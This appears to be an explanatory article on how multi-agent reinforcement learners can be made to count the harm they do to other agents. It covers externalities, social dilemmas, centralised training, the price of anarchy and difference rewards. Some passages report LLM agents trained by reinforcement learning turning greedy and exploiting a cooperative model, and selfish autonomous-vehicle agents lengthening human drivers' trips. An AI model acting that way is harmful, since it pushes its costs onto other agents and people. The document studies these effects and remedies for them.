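# How learning agents can be made to count the harm they do to other agents

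## What it means for one learning agent to harm another

A learning agent is a computer program that improves its behaviour by trial and error. It observes some part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, to collect more total reward. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning and have used it to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots and software agents.

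Each agent has its own reward. When several agents share a road, a market or a web server, one agent's action can lower another's reward, and the first agent's own reward does not include that loss. Economists call such an effect an externality. Internalising it means making the agent that causes the harm take it into account when deciding what to do. Economists have proposed taxes, liability, bargaining and tradable permits to do this, and AI researchers have built learning versions of several of these.

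### Agents, rewards and welfare

The usual model of several learners in one place is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state once all agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. In the notation of Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, lightly simplified, agent i tries to maximise

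Jᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the list of all agents' actions at that step, and rᵢ is agent i's reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and π is the set of all agents' policies. Agent i's reward depends on every agent's actions, so other agents can harm it. But agent i adjusts only its own policy, and does so only to raise Jᵢ.

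Social welfare is the sum of all the agents' rewards. A transfer, meaning a payment from one agent to another, does not change the sum. Using this sum means counting a unit of reward as worth the same to every agent, which is a contestable choice. For example, an action that lowers one agent's reward by 8 and raises another's by 9 increases social welfare.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A learner's regret is how much less it earned than it would have earned with the best choice in hindsight. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, and several standard algorithms guarantee this.

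### An upstream agent and a downstream agent

*LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a paper on taxes for learning agents, adapts the textbook definition of an externality to Markov games. An externality exists whenever an agent's actions affect other agents in ways its own reward leaves out.

The smallest case has two agents. An upstream agent U chooses between two actions, Fast and Clean. A downstream agent D makes no choice and bears the result of U's.

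| U's action | U's reward | D's reward | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | −8 | −3 |
| Clean | 2 | 0 | 2 |

U picks Fast because it earns 5 that way and 2 otherwise. This comparison leaves out the 8 that D loses, so welfare ends at −3 when it could have been 2.

More training does not help, because a reinforcement learning algorithm pushes U's policy towards whatever raises U's return, which does not include D's reward. D's loss never affects U's rewards in this example, so U would learn the same policy whether D lost 800 or nothing. The harm an agent does can affect what it learns only if that harm changes its own later rewards, for example because the victim retaliates or a shared resource runs out.

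The numbers are a simplified version of a model in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024). Two firms sell a good at price p, and every unit the upstream firm makes costs the downstream firm a fixed amount α, for instance through pollution. On its own, the upstream firm expands until the cost of its last unit, c₁′(q₁), equals p. Welfare is highest at a smaller output, where c₁′(q₁) + α = p. When output can vary smoothly, the upstream firm therefore produces more than the best amount whenever α is above zero, however small.

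With only two actions, Fast can do some harm to D and still be the better choice for the pair. If Fast harmed D by only 2, the pair would get 5 − 2 = 3 from Fast and 2 from Clean, so nothing would need fixing. The goal is the highest welfare, which can include some harm.

Scheid and colleagues then let both players learn by trial and error in a repeated game, with neither knowing its rewards in advance. They proved that if the upstream player has a single favourite action, and that action lowers welfare whatever the downstream player does, then any no-regret algorithm for the upstream player produces a welfare loss that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This can happen even while both players' average regret goes to zero. In the table's example, after 1,000 rounds of Fast, U has no regret and D has none either, because no other action would have been better for it, but together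 they have forgone 5,000.

U does more damage the better it learns. While U still tries Clean in one round out of ten, it earns 4.7 a round on average, and average welfare is −2.5. Once it stops experimenting, its average rises to 5 and welfare falls to −3.

It is less obvious how large the externality is. D loses 8. But if U switched to Clean the pair would gain only 5, because U would give up 3. Hua and colleagues measure the second quantity. They take the welfare of the best joint action and subtract the welfare that results when agent i does what it actually did while everyone else still acts optimally:

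Eᵢ = Q*(s, a*) − Q(s, a*₋ᵢ, aᵢ)

Here Q is the long-run discounted welfare from state s, a* is the best joint action, and a*₋ᵢ is a* without agent i's action. For U and Fast, this gives 2 − (−3) = 5.

Both figures compare what happened with an imagined alternative, called the counterfactual baseline. Possible baselines include the agent being absent, the agent taking some default action, and everyone acting optimally. The choice of baseline can change whether an action counts as harm. If Clean is the default, U harms D by 8 when it picks Fast. If Fast is the default, because U has always run that way, then U does no harm by continuing, and switching to Clean benefits D by 8.

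### When the harm runs both ways

D cannot hit back. In most of the games that AI researchers study, though, every agent is upstream of every other. Give D the same two actions, and let each agent's Fast cost the other 8. Each cell shows U's reward and then D's:

| | D plays Clean | D plays Fast |
|---|---|---|
| U plays Clean | 2, 2 | −6, 5 |
| U plays Fast | 5, −6 | −3, −3 |

Fast earns an agent 3 more than Clean whatever the other agent does, so both choose Fast and each gets −3. If both had chosen Clean, each would have gotten 2. Both choosing Fast is the only Nash equilibrium. This game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off when all do.

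In a Markov game, cooperating is a whole policy rather than a single move, so the definition has to be adapted. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) did this for two players, and *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended it to any number. The extended definition divides policies into cooperating and defecting ones and compares their average payoffs. Universal cooperation must give a higher payoff than either universal defection or being a cooperator whom defectors exploit. There must also be greed (defecting gives a higher payoff when most others cooperate), fear (defecting gives a higher payoff when most others defect), or both. The table above has both, since 5 is greater than 2 and −3 is greater than −6.

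The one-sided case is harder in one respect, because D cannot retaliate and U gains nothing from restraint unless somebody pays it to hold back or charges it for the harm. In a social dilemma, all the agents stand to gain from an arrangement that binds them all, and agents that meet repeatedly can answer Fast with Fast. A method that teaches agents to reciprocate may therefore do very well on the Prisoner's Dilemma and still not help D.

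Learning agents do fall into social dilemmas in practice. Researchers have known since the 1990s that small neural networks, each trained on its own reward, tend to settle on permanent defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Language models start out with cooperative habits from human text and later training, but Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make them greedy too. They trained several open-source LLMs in three two-player games, with each model optimising its own reward and none told to be greedy. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with its name removed and its actions relabelled A and B so that a model could not recall the textbook answer. The other two were about dividing items, one of them with messages between the players. In all three games, average rewards converged to the level that greedy play produces. The trained models could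 also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that cooperated too readily (the team ran it with little reasoning effort).

Prompting can produce something similar without any training. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) combined strategies from models given a "collective" prompt with strategies from models given a "selfish" one, in groups of different sizes. In one game, Gemini's strategies kept welfare fairly high even when the whole group was selfish, while GPT's brought it close to the lowest possible level once selfish strategies were in the majority. For Claude and GPT, larger groups with a selfish majority also did worse than smaller ones.

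Piche and colleagues cite a case from outside the laboratory. Programs called crawlers, which collect training data for language models, competed to download from small code-hosting websites. Each crawler gained the data it downloaded, but their combined traffic resembled a deliberate attack and knocked some of the sites offline for everyone else.

### From Pigou to AI safety

The economics of harm to others is much older than learning software. Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that the state could tax an activity according to the harm it does to others, and Ronald Coase replied in 1960 that the parties could often reach an efficient result by bargaining. Both wrote about people and firms, which can be sued and taxed.

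AI safety researchers came to the subject through the problem of side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward function mentions only the box. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't specify penalties in advance for every object and every kind of damage. One remedy is to penalise any change to the environment, but this would also penalise changes that people like. As Amodei and colleagues write: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." They describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, meaning harm to the interests of other agents, including humans.

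Two years later, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) returned to side effects in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a survey of research on the safety of human-level AI, and gave polluting companies as an everyday example. One proposal was to subtract some measure of an agent's impact on the world from its reward. "How to measure impact remains a major open question," they wrote. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, credit the survey with posing the open problem of measuring social harm among many agents, and offer market mechanisms as a partial answer. That credit is a little generous, because Everitt and colleagues asked about impact in general, and their separate entry on multi-agent systems concerns copies of one AI running in parallel. Applying the question to many self-interested learners is largely Ng and colleagues'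 own reading, though the example of polluting companies makes it a natural one.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a practical example, in which an AI agent that orders supplies for a company repeats a bad order forty times before anyone checks. The orders affect the vendor, a rival supplier and, if the part ordered matters for safety, the workers who depend on it, none of whom took part in the decision to let the agent buy things.

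### Escape Room and Cleanup

Researchers test most remedies on small games, and two of these turn up again and again.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced a game called Escape Room. N agents start in a room with a lever and a door, and the door opens only if M of them pull the lever. An agent that leaves through the open door earns 10 and ends the game. An agent loses 1 for going to the lever or for going to the door while it is shut. With two agents, one of whom must pull the lever, the highest total reward is 10 − 1 = 9. With three agents, two of whom must pull it, the highest total is 10 − 2 = 8.

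An agent at the lever ends with −1, but would have earned 0 by staying put. In a single round, no agent has a reason to pull the lever, so the door stays shut and the equilibrium is for every agent to stay put and earn 0. Yang and colleagues' independent learners either stayed at the start or went to the closed door, and their collective return was negative, which is worse than the equilibrium.

The externality in Escape Room is a benefit, because the agent at the lever lets another agent earn a reward of 10 and earns nothing for doing so. But the problem is the same as with harm, because the agent's reward leaves out how its action affects others.

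Cleanup, from Hughes and colleagues, is closer to a video game. Five agents move around a grid, each seeing only part of it, and get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. The apples grow in a field that depends on a distant aquifer. As waste builds up in the aquifer, apples grow more slowly, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts just above that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the aquifer. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the aquifer is too far from the field to collect apples. Agents can also use a punishment beam to reduce one another's reward.

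Hughes and colleagues checked that this is a social dilemma by removing some agents' ability to clean, giving the rest a small group reward to encourage them to clean, and comparing what the free-riders and the cleaners earned. Ordinary selfish learners failed to find good outcomes for the group, partly because their interests conflict and partly because apples appear well after the cleaning that produced them, which makes the connection hard to learn. Escape Room has much less of this problem with delay, so success there is weaker evidence.

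Researchers also change the rules of Cleanup from paper to paper. Yang and colleagues used two agents on maps of 7×7 and 10×10 squares, and each agent could see the whole map. Their selfish learners did learn to clean, but then lost reward by competing for the apples. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### Who must know, agree and enforce

There are three broad ways to get U to choose Clean. Central optimisation puts one body in charge of training all the agents and gives them a common goal, usually social welfare. If U is trained on the sum of both rewards, it gets −3 for Fast and 2 for Clean, so Clean becomes its better choice. Distributed learning lets each agent learn for itself but changes what it learns from, for example by adding a term for D's losses to U's reward or by letting D pay U. Mechanism design sets the rules of the interaction, for example through a tax or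 an auction, so that self-interested agents produce a desired outcome. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) draw a similar distinction in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* between research from the standpoint of an individual agent and research from that of a social planner.

On paper all three can deliver Clean, so what separates them is what they demand.

Someone has to know how much each agent stands to lose. D knows that it loses 8, but U may not know this, and D has a reason to report 20 if it can get compensation. U has a reason to exaggerate the 3 it would give up. A central trainer needs to know both reward functions. Ng and colleagues note that a tax authority needs to put a fairly accurate price on the harm.

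A central trainer would also need the consent of U's owner, who has little reason to hand U over because Clean leaves U worse off by 3 unless U receives something in return. Yang and colleagues rule out central training for this reason and because it scales badly to large populations.

Somebody also has to enforce the result, which means observing what U did and ensuring that the payment or penalty is carried out. Central optimisation needs the least enforcement as long as the trainer keeps control of the agents, since a trained policy has no payment to avoid. A tax, by contrast, needs an authority that can collect it.

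A method can also need more information during training than in use. Piche and colleagues propose a training method that takes account of how well the other agent is doing, so it needs information about both agents' rewards during training. The finished agent needs only its own observations. Two companies could run such agents against each other without sharing any data, as long as they had shared reward information during training.

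## Training all agents for the common good

The most direct remedy is to stop letting the agents decide separately. A central optimiser searches over joint policies, each of which lays down what every agent does, and picks the one with the highest total reward:

π* = argmax over π of Σᵢ Jᵢ(π)

Any loss that one agent causes another is already part of this sum, so no externality remains among the agents it covers. In the game where U and D can each harm the other, the totals are:

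| | D plays Clean | D plays Fast |
|---|---|---|
| U plays Clean | 4 | −1 |
| U plays Fast | −1 | −6 |

Moving either agent from Fast to Clean always adds 5 to the total, so the optimiser chooses Clean for both. The result is the same if the agents still choose for themselves but each receives the total as its reward. This team reward turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game in which both agents have the same goal.

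Agents that share a team reward can still miss the best joint outcome. In Escape Room with three agents, two must pull the lever to open the door. If all three stay put, the team gets 0. If one goes to the lever alone, the door stays shut and the team gets −1. Staying put is therefore still a Nash equilibrium, and agents that each adjust only their own policy can get stuck there. An optimiser that compares joint actions would find the best outcome, which gives the team 8.

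### Pigou's two roads

How much central control can gain depends on how badly selfish agents do without it. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, works this out for traffic, starting from an example of Pigou's. Many drivers travel between the same two points, each a negligible share of the traffic. One road always takes one hour. The other is shorter but gets congested, and takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The congested road never takes more than an hour, so selfish drivers all use it. Then x is 1 and every driver's trip takes an hour.

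If a share x takes the congested road and the rest take the fixed one, the average cost is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1

This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers still have a travel time of 1, and the other half now have a travel time of 1/2. Nobody is worse off than before, but drivers won't keep to this split on their own, because anyone on the fixed road could cut their travel time almost in half by switching.

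A driver who joins the congested road takes time x to travel it and also slows down everyone already on it, which adds another x to the total travel time. Selfish drivers compare x with 1 and keep joining until they are all on that road. Drivers who counted the delay to others would compare 2x with 1 and stop joining once half of them were on it. Road tolls are meant to make drivers take this delay into account.

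The price of anarchy is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total travel time. Here it is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Roughgarden proves that it can't exceed 4/3 on any network, however large, if each driver is a tiny share of the traffic and each road's travel time rises in a straight line with its traffic. On such a network, a central planner can cut total travel time by at most a quarter.

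The price of anarchy is higher when costs rise more steeply with traffic. Suppose the cost of the congested road is x¹⁰, which stays close to zero until the road is nearly full. Selfish drivers still all take it, at a cost of 1 each. Under the best plan, about 21% of them take the fixed road instead and the average cost falls to about 0.28, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. This ratio grows without limit as the exponent rises.

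### Drivers who are still learning

These figures describe traffic that has reached an equilibrium, and learning agents may never reach one. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, shows that many of the bounds hold anyway. Write C(s) for the total cost of an outcome s, Cᵢ for player i's share of it and s* for the best outcome. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for all outcomes s and s*,

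Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s)

The left-hand side is a sum with one term per player. Each term is the cost that player would have if it alone switched from s to its part in s*, while the others stayed as they were.

No player gains by switching in an equilibrium, so C(s) is at most the left-hand side, which is at most λC(s*) + μC(s). If μ is below 1, rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*). Roughgarden shows that λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 work when the number of drivers is finite and costs rise in a straight line, which makes the bound 5/2.

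Equilibrium matters to the argument only because it means that no player would do better by switching to its fixed part in s*. No-regret learners satisfy the same condition on average, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. Their average total cost is therefore also at most 5/2 times the optimum in the long run, even if they never stop changing routes.

The bound of 5/2 is much weaker than 4/3, and an example with only four drivers reaches it. Each driver can take a short path or a detour. The total travel time is 4 if all take the short path and 10 if all take the detour, and both outcomes are equilibria. On parallel roads like Pigou's, when a finite number of drivers each settle on one road, their total travel time is at most 4/3 times the lowest possible. But the smoothness argument alone does not prove this, and the 4/3 bound does not apply to learners.

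None of this helps U and D. Smoothness in effect limits how much harm players can do one another relative to the total cost. A driver who adds to a traffic jam is also delayed by it, whereas U bears none of D's loss, however large it is. Scheid and colleagues showed that no-regret learners in games of this kind can lose welfare in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Training together, acting apart

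A central optimiser could also control every agent while the system runs, but it would then need all their observations at every step. Most research centralises only the training. The learning algorithm can use all the agents' observations, actions and rewards during training, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations alone. This is usually called centralised training with decentralised execution.

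The difficulty is to turn one team reward into separate policies. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, proposed learning a value for each agent such that the values add up to the team's:

Q_team = Σᵢ Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ)

Here oᵢ is what agent i observes, aᵢ is its action and Q_team is the team's expected future reward. The algorithm, VDN, compares the sum with the actual team reward and uses the error to update every agent's Qᵢ, so it needs no separate record of each agent's contribution.

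The two-way game between U and D shows how this affects an externality. If each agent has a value of 2 for Clean and −3 for Fast, the sums are 4, −1, −1 and −6, which match the totals in the table above. The −3 is the 5 that an agent gains from Fast minus the 8 that the other loses. The algorithm doesn't need the 8 as a separate input, because the team totals already include it. After training, each agent picks Clean by looking only at its own values.

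This works because the best joint action consists of each agent's best action by its own Qᵢ. Researchers call this condition Individual-Global-Max, and *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes it as the assumption behind value-decomposition methods. It also saves a lot of computation because the maximum over all joint actions can be found one agent at a time, as *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) points out for VDN.

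A plain sum satisfies the condition but is restrictive, because an action must add the same amount whatever the other agents do. QMIX, a later method, uses a neural network to combine the individual values. The network can be nonlinear, but the team value must never fall when one agent's value rises. An action can then matter more or less depending on what the others do, but it can't change from helpful to harmful.

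Traffic breaks that rule even with just two drivers on Pigou's roads, each making up half the traffic. If both take the congested road, or both take the fixed road, each has a travel time of 1, for a total of 2. If they split up, the total is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. The better road for one driver, judged by the team's total, therefore depends entirely on which road the other takes. Neither a sum of separate values nor QMIX's network can represent this. If VDN trains on all four combinations equally often, its best prediction is a total of 1.75 for each of them, which gives neither driver a reason to prefer either road. The problem goes away if one driver leaves later and can observe which road the other took, since its values can then depend on that observation.

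Another family of methods estimates a single value for the whole team. Each agent has its own policy, and a separate network, called a critic, estimates how well the team is doing from all the agents' observations and, in some versions, their actions. Training uses these estimates to improve the policies, and the trained agents act without the critic. MAPPO, a common baseline in this field, works this way.

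### Who earned the team reward

A team reward includes every agent's losses, but it doesn't separate the effects of each agent's actions. Suppose ten agents share a reward, and one does something useful just as another makes a mistake that does more harm. The total falls, so training discourages what all ten did, including the useful action. An agent that did nothing can also be rewarded for a teammate's success.

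Sunehag and colleagues found such spurious rewards both in fully central learners and in agents that learned separately. They also found a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent does the work and another learns to do little or nothing. An inexperienced agent that tries something new may get in a competent teammate's way and lower the team reward, so it learns to keep still. Splitting the team value gave better results across their tests, particularly when the agents also shared network weights or had channels for passing information.

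When more agents share a reward, it is harder for each one to learn how its own actions affect that reward. If 1,000 drivers share a reward based on their total travel time, a driver who saves the others half a minute has to detect that saving in a total that may vary by hours from day to day. Researchers have therefore also designed rewards that isolate one agent's contribution.

### Too many combinations

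A more basic problem with central optimisation is the number of joint actions, which is kⁿ for n agents with k actions each. With five actions each, ten agents have about 9.8 million joint actions at every step, and twenty agents have about 95 trillion. VDN needs only 50 values per step for the ten agents, five for each, which is why researchers accept its restrictions.

*Coordination Matters* (2026) compared nine algorithms on cooperative tasks of increasing size. A standard central learner, which had a separate output for every joint action, was competitive in the smallest tasks but became unworkable in larger ones. A central learner that broke the joint action into parts could run at every size. But none of the three approaches, central control, central training and fully separate learning, did best on all the measures, which included total reward and how often agents got in each other's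 way.

Partial observation adds a difficulty that no output layer can remove. When each agent sees only part of the situation, a policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have had. An agent with two actions and two possible observations per step can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different histories over five steps, so it has 2³¹ possible policies, or about two billion. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies, and a sixth step would raise that to about 8.5 × 10³⁷.

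Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best joint plan in this setting is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. This makes it one of the hardest problems whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in a time that grows only as a power of its size, and this has been proved without assuming an open conjecture like P ≠ NP. The result concerns exact solutions in the worst case. A trained team can still do very well in a particular environment, but nobody can generally guarantee that it has found the optimum.

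### Larger teams in 2026

Much recent work on training larger numbers of agents tries to keep the central part of the system small. If a critic takes in every agent's observations and actions, its input grows with the number of agents. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Jensen and Goppelsroeder, 2026) fixes the size of the input by limiting each agent's critic to the k nearest agents. In small simulated worlds, this method did as well as or better than the version that uses every agent, and its running time grew more slowly as agents were added.

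This shortcut is risky for externalities because it assumes that an agent affects only its neighbours. In Cleanup, the agents that benefit from a clean aquifer are collecting apples in a distant field, and a polluted river can do harm far downstream. A critic that covers only the neighbours would again leave out those effects.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) puts the usual limit for centrally trained methods at a few dozen agents, and reports running a decentralised method with 1,000. The agents are buildings of two types. The method trains one policy for each type, and every building of that type uses it. Training both policies took 27 minutes in total on an ordinary 16-core processor. While they run, the buildings agree among themselves on a common number that acts much like a price on the limits they share. The method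 is for problems in which each agent's own state responds only to its own actions, and agents affect one another only through the shared limits. Such problems are much easier than Cleanup.

*A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a method built on a single-agent learner with MAPPO, a central training method, in teams of 2 to 128 agents, on grids that grow with the team. Teams of every size train for about two billion agent-steps in total, so each agent gets about 500 million steps in a team of four and about 16 million in a team of 128. *s³* (2026) applies cooperative training to two small language models from the Qwen3 family and evaluates them in teams of up to 16.

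### Learning vehicles in city traffic

Route choice is a good test of these ideas, because Pigou's example shows what selfish drivers do and planners would like to know whether software does better. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated 22 drivers who each choose between two routes every day. The routes cross, and vehicles on the shorter one must give way to those on the longer one. At first all the drivers are simulated humans, who adjust their choices to the travel times they experience until traffic settles near an equilibrium. Then autonomous vehicles replace ten of them and start to learn.

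The team compared seven standard algorithms. In three, each vehicle learns independently. The other four, including VDN, QMIX and MAPPO, use central information during training. Some algorithms never found the best pattern of routes, and others found it only after enough simulated days to equal several years of commuting.

This is surprising because the vehicles had no social dilemma to overcome. Psarou (2026) explains in *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, in this network, the pattern that is best for traffic as a whole is also best for the individual vehicles. The failure came from the learning process, because ten vehicles were changing their behaviour at once and each made the others' experience out of date. When the researchers also varied departure times at random and let the human drivers adapt, the vehicles did not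 reach the optimum even after long training. They also did not reach it in a model of the real road network of Ingolstadt, a German city, where travel times kept fluctuating.

A follow-up on the same two routes indicates how much selfish vehicles delay human drivers. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) measured average travel times at the end of training, without random variation in traffic. Human drivers took 64 seconds when selfish vehicles had learned with MAPPO, and 70 seconds when the vehicles had learned with an independent method. When the vehicles' reward also counted the delay to other traffic, human drivers took 51 to 52 seconds under either algorithm. The vehicles' own trips were also faster than with selfish training.

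Results were similar on larger networks. *URB* (2025), a benchmark built by many of the same researchers, replaced 40% of the drivers with autonomous vehicles on three real road networks with 222 to 1,035 drivers. QMIX improved on the human baseline only in the smallest network, and human travel times increased in every case.

By October 2026, the vehicles had become better at reducing their own travel times. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) trained selfish vehicles, each learning independently, for 10,000 simulated days in the Ingolstadt network, where they again made up 40% of the traffic. Their travel times were 3.7% shorter than those of the human drivers they replaced, while the remaining humans' travel times rose by 1.7%. With 1,000 vehicles and four routes each, there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible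 joint actions, too many to try them all and find out how far this outcome is from the optimum.

A simulator can run through ten thousand days, or about 27 years, quickly, but it has to predict how people will respond, and Psarou, Akman and colleagues stress that no accurate models of human route choice exist. Training on real streets would avoid that problem but expose the city's drivers to the agents' mistakes.

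### Whose total, and who chooses it

Central training removes externalities only among the agents whose rewards are in the sum. Training a fleet of vehicles to minimise its own total travel time gives it no incentive to avoid delaying other drivers. The fleet probably pursues its own interest more effectively than a single selfish driver, because its vehicles can coordinate. If the trainer summed the rewards of U and a second upstream agent but left out D's, both upstream agents would still choose Fast.

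Training agents on the sum of everyone's rewards requires everyone's consent. An agent's goals are usually private, as Ng and colleagues note, and its owner may have good reasons to keep them that way. A delivery company that gave its routing objective to a central trainer would reveal which deliveries it considers urgent. The company might also end up worse off, as U's owner would if U switched to Clean. Hua and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, consider team-reward methods unsuited to self-interested agents.

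Car companies are an example, because several competing fleets may soon share the same streets. *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial*, the later version of Psarou, Akman and colleagues' vehicle study, calls on city authorities to monitor and critically evaluate the routing algorithms that companies propose. This oversight would require much less of the companies than joint training. It can catch a harmful algorithm, but it leaves each company's objective unchanged and so gives companies no reason to write algorithms that take account of harm to others.

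Even with full consent, the result depends on how much each agent counts. Suppose the optimiser multiplies U's reward by a weight w and leaves D's alone. Fast is then worth 5w − 8 and Clean is worth 2w, so the optimiser picks Fast when w is above 8/3. A weight can take effect without anyone deliberately choosing it, because rewards in reinforcement learning have no natural unit. If U's owner reports U's rewards on a scale three times as large, the optimiser compares 15 − 8 = 7 for Fast with 6 for Clean and picks Fast.

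The Ingolstadt results show that the choice of weights can decide whether a change counts as a gain or a loss. Average travel time across all vehicles fell by 0.5% after the selfish vehicles arrived, so an optimiser that weighted everyone's time equally would have scored the change as an improvement, even though the 60% who still drove themselves were worse off. The change would count as a loss only if their time were weighted more than about one and a half times as heavily as everyone else's.

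## Putting harm to others into an agent's own reward

Separate agents, each with its own owner and learning algorithm, can still take account of one another if each one's reward includes the harm it does to others. This is a form of reward shaping, adding a term to an agent's reward to change what it learns to do. For example, U earns 5 from Fast while D loses 8. If U's designer subtracts D's loss from U's reward, U gets −3 for Fast and 2 for Clean, so it learns to pick Clean. But the designer first has to measure the harm, and the result depends on the counterfactual baseline.

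### Three baselines for U and D

Suppose D gets 0 both when U is absent and when U runs Clean. The table shows how much Fast harms D under each baseline and how far each of U's actions moves social welfare from its baseline level.

| Baseline | Harm to D from Fast | Welfare change from Fast | Welfare change from Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| U absent | 8 | −3 | 2 |
| Default action is Clean | 8 | −5 | 0 |
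| Default action is Fast | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Joint optimum | 8 | −5 | 0 |

The last two columns differ by 5 in every row, so an agent that learns from the change in welfare prefers Clean by the same margin whichever baseline its designer picks. The baseline matters a great deal if someone wants to bill U, because the amount could be 8, 5, 3 or nothing. It also matters if the designer subtracts harm but gives no credit for benefits. With Fast as the default, U's reward is then 5 for Fast and 2 for Clean, so it keeps polluting.

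In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) prefer to measure harm against a default action rather than the agent's absence. They would compare a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent doctor's decision with standard practice. They define harm as the amount by which the default would have left a person better off, or zero if it wouldn't have, so gains to one person can't cancel losses to another.

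The main example from Richens and colleagues is a choice between two drugs for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. An agent that maximises social welfare as a plain sum of rewards is therefore indifferent between them. But the first drug harms nobody, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the expected harm from the expected benefit to patients, so their agent prefers the first drug whenever λ is above zero.

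### Two polluters who each do no harm

The same river could instead have two upstream agents, U1 and U2. Each earns 5 from Fast and 2 from Clean, and D loses 8 whether one or both of them run Fast. Welfare is 5 + 5 − 8 = 2 when both run Fast, but would be 2 + 2 = 4 if both ran Clean.

If only one of U1 and U2 disappears, D still loses 8, so each polluter's marginal harm is zero even though together they cause the whole loss. Measuring harm against a default action doesn't help either. If U1 alone switches to Clean, welfare falls from 2 to −1, because U1 gives up 3 and D gains nothing.

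Philosophers call a similar problem preemption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) discusses a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack when something else would have killed him anyway. A simple counterfactual comparison implies that the heart attack did him no harm. The paper instead considers what actually caused the death and compares the outcome with a default in which Batman lives. The polluters' case is slightly different because both causes operate at once, but in each case the victim would have suffered the same loss without the cause in question.

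The joint-optimum baseline does charge both polluters. The formula of Hua and colleagues takes the best possible welfare, 4, and subtracts the welfare when U1 runs Fast and U2 acts optimally, −1, so it charges each polluter 5. Each then gets 0 from Fast and 2 from Clean, whatever the other does, so both switch to Clean. If both ran Fast anyway, the charges would total 10, more than D lost, so they work better as a deterrent than as a measure of damages. This baseline also requires somebody to know the best joint action, which is the same hard problem that central optimisation faces. Hua and colleagues train a tax planner to approximate the answer.

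### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, turn a counterfactual into a reward for each agent:

Δᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

G is social welfare, a is the list of all agents' actions, and cᵢ is a fixed default that replaces agent i's action. Researchers now call Δᵢ the difference reward. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an earlier paper, calls it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never existed.

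The second term of the reward Δᵢ does not depend on what agent i does. So if agent i changes its action while the others keep theirs, Δᵢ and G change by the same amount, and any change that raises the agent's reward also raises welfare. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which credits agents in a team by removing one and comparing results, also requires that the imagined outcome not depend on the removed agent's action.

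A team reward also passes this test because it is G itself, but the difference reward is easier to learn from. In the game where U and D can each harm the other, the team reward is 4 or −1 when U runs Clean and −1 or −6 when it runs Fast, depending on what D does, so U can receive −1 for either action. With Clean as the default, U's difference reward is 0 for Clean and −5 for Fast, whatever D does.

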